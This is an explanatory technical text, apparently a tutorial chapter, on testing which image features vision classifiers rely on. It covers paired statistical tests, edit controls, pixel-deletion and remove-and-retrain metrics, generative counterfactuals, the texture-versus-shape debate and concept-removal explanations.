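The effect is (24 − 6)/200, or 9 percentage points. Only the 30 dogs with different results on the two backgrounds tell us anything about it. If the background made no difference, each of these dogs would be as likely to fail only on grass as only on snow. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

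χ² = (24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8

A value this high would arise by chance about once in a thousand times (p ≈ 0.001). The 95 percent range for the effect runs from about 4 to 14 points. If the engineer had used 200 dogs for the snow pictures and 200 different ones for the grass pictures, the same error rates would have been weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.02. Pairing removes the variation that arises because some dogs are harder to recognize than others.

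The average is a net effect, since the table shows that snow caused 24 mistakes and prevented 6. Making the classifier ignore the background would probably not fix its mistakes on 20 of the 44 dogs it misclassified on snow, because it also misclassified those 20 on grass.

The result also depends on what replaces the snow. Perhaps lawns make the classifier more likely to answer "husky", and snow has no effect. A third version on bare pavement would help show whether the snow or the lawn changed the answer. The engineer can also let f be the classifier's score for "wolf" instead of right or wrong, which reveals shifts too small to change the label.

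### The control edit

Suppose all 200 dogs originally stood on grass, and the engineer cut them out and pasted them onto snow. Only the snow pictures then have cut marks around the fur, and these marks might be causing the classifier's errors.

To measure the effect of editing alone, the engineer pastes each dog onto a different patch of grass. If the classifier gets 42 of these control pictures wrong, compared with 26 of the originals, editing accounts for 8 of the 9 percentage points and snow for 1. If it gets 27 wrong, snow accounts for 8.5 points. The fairest comparison is therefore between pasted snow and pasted grass. This comparison can still mislead if the edit leaves different traces on the two backgrounds, such as a dark fringe around the dog that stands out more against white.

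### Pasting and rendering

Pasting a dog onto a new background doesn't completely separate it from its old surroundings. A husky photographed on grass has greenish light on its belly and all its paws in view, while a husky in real snow may have white flakes on its coat and hidden paws. Pasting the first husky onto snow leaves out these signs of snow, so the test may understate the effect of snow on the classifier. The edited picture may also have impossible shadows or a dog of the wrong size, which could make the classifier fail for other reasons.

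Rendering avoids cut marks by building the whole scene on a computer. 3DB, a tool released in 2021 for debugging vision models, places three-dimensional models of objects in virtual scenes and varies properties such as the background, lighting and camera position. An engineer could render the same husky near and far, on snow and on grass, and measure the effects of distance and snow separately. But the classifier may respond quite differently to a rendered husky than to a photographed one. If it does much worse on rendered dogs than on real ones, its response to rendered snow is weak evidence about real snow.

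### Deleting pixels

The quickest edit is to cover the snow with gray and see whether the answer changes from "wolf" to "husky". Researchers use the same idea in deletion tests, which judge a heatmap by how fast the classifier's score falls as they replace its top-ranked pixels step by step. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, describe a common measure, the area over the perturbation curve:

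AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(x_k)]

Here x₀ is the original image, x_k is the image after k of L steps, and f is the score for the predicted class. The sum runs from k = 1 to L, and researchers average the result over many images. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.3, the AOPC is (0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3. A higher value is supposed to mean that the heatmap highlights pixels the classifier relies on.

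Tomsett and colleagues tried several such measures on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, using four heatmap methods and an edge detector. The scores depended on whether they replaced pixels with the dataset's average color or with random colors. The measures were often unreliable for individual heatmaps, and they agreed too poorly with each other to be measuring the same property.

A more basic problem is that a photograph full of gray holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange, regardless of what the missing pixels showed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 classified 76.7 percent of intact ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.5 percent after they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image with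 the average color. New networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.5 percent. Lost information therefore explains only about 13 points of the 76-point fall, and most of the rest came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

### The choice of fill-in value

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 heatmap methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the deleted pixels with a range of fill-ins, including black, average colors, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods in the deletion test changed a great deal with the fill-in, so the choice isn't neutral, and someone could pick a fill-in that makes a favorite method win.

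The same thing happens in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose two pixels have weights of 3 and 1 and values of 0.1 and 0.9. Turning the first black lowers the score by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and turning the second black lowers it by 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the second matters more. Adding 0.5 to each raises the score by 1.5 and 0.5, so the first matters more. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are among the best methods for such a model when the fill-in is black, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best when the fill-in is added noise. Neither ranking is wrong, because turning a pixel black and changing it a little test different things.

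They also found that the fill-ins that removed the most information, judged by how far the network's scores fell, made the images least like its training images. Most fill-ins were not neutral either, since the network assigned a class with high confidence even when the fill-in covered the whole image.

The insertion test instead starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings depended much less on the fill-in, but 80 percent of its score came from steps where the image was still very unfamiliar to the network. Picard and colleagues think the test mainly rewards heatmaps that quickly make the image look normal again.

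An engineer who covers the snow should therefore try several fill-ins and report all the results. Covering an equally large area elsewhere in the background is a useful control. If covering the sky changes "wolf" to "husky" just as often, the snow has no special effect on the prediction.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to the network. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a heatmap for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average color. It then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the heatmaps ranked the informative pixels highest, the new networks should do badly.

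The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, which combine heatmaps from many noisy copies of an image, did much better. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single heatmap.

ROAR tests whether the remaining pixels contain useful information, and a retrained network may use information that the original one ignored. If someone deletes the snow from every photograph and retrains, the new classifier will probably learn to use the dogs' faces and remain accurate, even if the old one relied heavily on snow. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of repeated information is removed.

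ROAR scores can also improve when a heatmap gains no information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps before running the test. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. The likely reason is that blurred heatmaps delete solid patches instead of scattered dots, and a network can infer a missing dot from its neighbors. When pixels were deleted from bird photographs without reference to the network, retrained networks were still 71 percent accurate after losing half of the pixels at random, but only 28 percent accurate after losing one random rectangle of the same area.

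### Generated counterfactual images

Generative models can make changes that look natural, and they don't need anyone to name the cause first. A counterfactual image is a copy of a photograph with just enough changes to make the classifier give a different answer. One can write the search for it as

minimize loss(f(x′), target) + λ × d(x, x′)

where x is the photograph, x′ is an image the generator can produce, and "target" is the desired answer. The loss is small when the classifier gives that answer, d measures how much the image has changed, and λ sets how strongly to penalize changes. Without a generator, the search would usually end in an adversarial example, with changes too faint to see. The generator limits it to images that look realistic.

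*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), by Alex DeGrave and colleagues, examined classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that look similar. A generative model altered skin images until a classifier's prediction changed, and dermatologists described the differences in medical terms. The classifiers used some of the same signs as dermatologists, such as the pattern of pigment in a spot, but also undesirable ones, such as the color balance of the picture and the texture of the surrounding skin.

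These edits give inspection a better starting point than a folder of mistakes does, because every change the dermatologists saw was part of an edit that had changed the prediction. But an edit may change several things at once, and an expert may name the most visible change when a fainter one caused the new prediction. Color balance is easy to check, since a photograph's colors can be shifted without changing anything else, but a pigment pattern is harder to isolate.

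Other teams have used similar methods for other organs. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a system that adds signs of disease to a photograph of a healthy retina while keeping the patient's blood vessels and optic disc. Specialists judged the results realistic. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* found visible differences linked to race in X-rays. Its method freezes the classifier before training the generator, so the explanations concern the original classifier rather than a retrained one.

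A realistic edit may still be a poor test of a suspected cause. A generator learns from photographs in which attributes occur together, so when it adds snow it may also thicken the dog's coat and dim the light. It may also be unable to reproduce a faint compression trace. If that trace is the real cause, the search will find another way to change the answer and the cause will stay hidden.

### The dispute over texture and shape

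Visualizations of networks often showed object parts such as wheels and windows, and many researchers believed that networks recognize a car by assembling its shape from such parts. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) suspected that networks rely more on surface patterns such as fur. Their paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, is the best-known use of altered images to test what networks rely on, and its results contradicted what inspection had suggested.

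The researchers first tried silhouettes and outline drawings, which contain shape but little texture. Networks did much worse on these than people did, but this could have been because the networks had trained on photographs and had never seen drawings. The researchers therefore made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the patterns of another. They made 1,280 of these pictures from 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures. The networks had classified all the original photographs and textures correctly.

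Ten people and four networks chose among 16 categories for each picture. The measure was

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

which leaves out answers that match neither. People had a shape share of 95.9 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 percent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 percent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 percent for VGG-16. Another group of people, whom the researchers told to ignore shape and name the texture, still often named the shape.

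Geirhos and colleagues also changed the training data by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained a ResNet-50 on these images, its shape share on the cat-and-elephant pictures rose to 81 percent. The preference for texture therefore came from the training data rather than the network's architecture.

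Later researchers asked whether the pictures themselves favored texture over shape. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) edited the same pictures and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on them.

| Version of the pictures | Shape share | Answers matching shape or texture |
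|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Background replaced with white | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% |

Halving an object's size leaves a quarter of its textured area but half of its outline, so texture loses more than shape. With the same weights, the network appears to rely more on texture in one version of the image and more on shape in another. But a white background also makes the outline clearer, so it is not obvious which version is fairest. Geirhos and colleagues had seen a hint of this when they filled silhouettes with texture on a white background and the networks relied less on texture.

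Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise two more objections. The texture often carries color and pieces of outline with it, and the people in the original study answered by clicking on icons that showed shapes. Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicting cues by weakening one cue at a time. They cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed color. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

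| | Tiles shuffled, 3 × 3 | Tiles shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | No color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The smaller tiles break up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The pattern varied with the subject matter, and networks for aerial images relied strongly on texture.

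These edits are not equally strong, though. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about 52 percent of the texture in a photograph, while shuffling the smaller tiles left about 18 percent of the shape. A weaker edit will usually do less damage, so the 80 and 28 percent for the basic ResNet-50 don't by themselves show that it relies more on shape than on texture. Shuffling also creates straight edges between the tiles, and the researchers acknowledge that such artifacts could affect the results.

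Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of small bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape, while Burgert and colleagues count small parts as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that uses small patterns and relies less than people do on how those patterns are arranged.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked whether people can recognize the two cues in the original pictures. Agreement among 88 participants, corrected for chance, was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. They also object that the shape share doesn't show how well a network recognizes either cue. A network that recognizes 8 percent of the shapes and 2 percent of the textures has the same shape share, 80 percent, as one that recognizes 80 and 20 percent.

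The list of allowed answers also affects the measured preference for shape or texture. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in 4 percent of the pictures and the texture in 21 percent. With a restricted list, they named the shape in 20 percent and the texture in 30 percent. These averages give a shape share (shape answers divided by shape and texture answers combined) of 16 percent with all labels and 40 percent with the restricted list.

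Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate pictures for shape and texture, and scored each cue by how high the correct label ranks among all the network's answers:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rankᵢ

A correct label counts as 1 in first place and 1/2 in second place. On this test, texture accounted for 49 percent of a ResNet-50's combined sensitivity, whereas the original test gave a texture preference of 77 percent. But the new test's designers chose classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, or a distinctive texture, such as strawberries, and made sure that networks could recognize both. This selection probably pushes the result towards an even split. They also judged the new test partly by whether it gave the results they expected for different training methods, which is weak support if those expectations are wrong.

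The 22 percent figure for ResNet-50 therefore depends on the background, the size of the object and the list of answers. The retraining result is more reliable because it compares two networks on the same pictures, so a flaw in the pictures affects both. But the shape share could still have risen because the network became worse at recognizing textures, without getting better at shapes.

### Validating the edit

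The same doubts apply to the engineer's snow pictures. Before trusting the 9-point effect, the engineer can show the edited pictures to people who don't know the classifier's answers and ask them what the background is and whether anything about the dog looks odd. If they recognize the grass every time but mistake a quarter of the snow backgrounds for sand or fog, the snow edit is too weak and the measured effect is probably smaller than the real one.

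Comparing the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the two versions can also reveal side effects of the edit that people can't see. Snow is usually brighter than grass, and the classifier may be responding to brightness alone. A version with concrete as bright as the snow would test this.

Repeating the experiment with a different kind of edit is a stronger check, because pasting, rendering and generating leave different traces. If all three give an effect of 6 to 12 points, an editing artifact is an unlikely explanation. If only the pasted pictures show an effect, the engineer should suspect that the pasting caused it.

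### Changing the training data or the network

Editing test images shows what a trained classifier responds to, but not why it learned to respond that way. To test whether the training data is responsible, the engineer can make snow equally common among huskies and wolves, retrain, and repeat the experiment with the 200 dogs. Two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different networks, so the engineer needs to train several networks on the original data and several on the balanced data. If balancing the data means discarding photographs, the engineer should also remove the same number at random from the original data before training on it. Otherwise, a change in the effect of snow might be due to the smaller training set.

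Researchers can also change the network's internal activity. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* identifies the ten internal concepts that seem most important for a class and replaces the activity of each with its average value. The table shows mean accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes.

| Network | Unchanged | Ten random concepts replaced | Ten top concepts replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
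| DINO | 76% | 73% | 62% |
| Supervised vision transformer | 70% | 66% | 44% |

Replacing random concepts is the control. It changed accuracy by 3 to 6 points, in one case raising it, so a change of that size is little evidence of a cause. CLIP's accuracy fell to 22 percent, a far larger change, but the evidence for DINO is weaker.

Removing one concept at a time can miss a cause. If snow and pine trees are each enough to make the network answer "wolf", removing either one doesn't change the answer because the other remains.

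*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* addresses this by testing sets of concepts. A contrastive explanation is a set whose removal changes the model's answer. An abductive explanation is a set that is enough to keep the answer when all other concepts are removed. Neither kind of set includes unnecessary concepts. In the example, snow and pine trees together form a contrastive explanation, and each alone is an abductive one. For misclassified images, the same search can find concepts whose removal corrects the answer.

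With 20 concepts, there are about a million possible sets. The method saves work by assuming that if the network still gives its original answer with some concepts removed, putting one back won't change that answer. Experiments support this assumption, but it may not hold for every network.

The method translates the classifier's internal activity into CLIP's vector space and compares it with CLIP's vectors for a list of phrases, such as "snow", so it can find only concepts on that list. Removing one concept can also weaken others. For example, an engineer who removes "snow" may remove part of "white fur". The engineer can check for this by measuring the strength of the other concepts before and after the removal.
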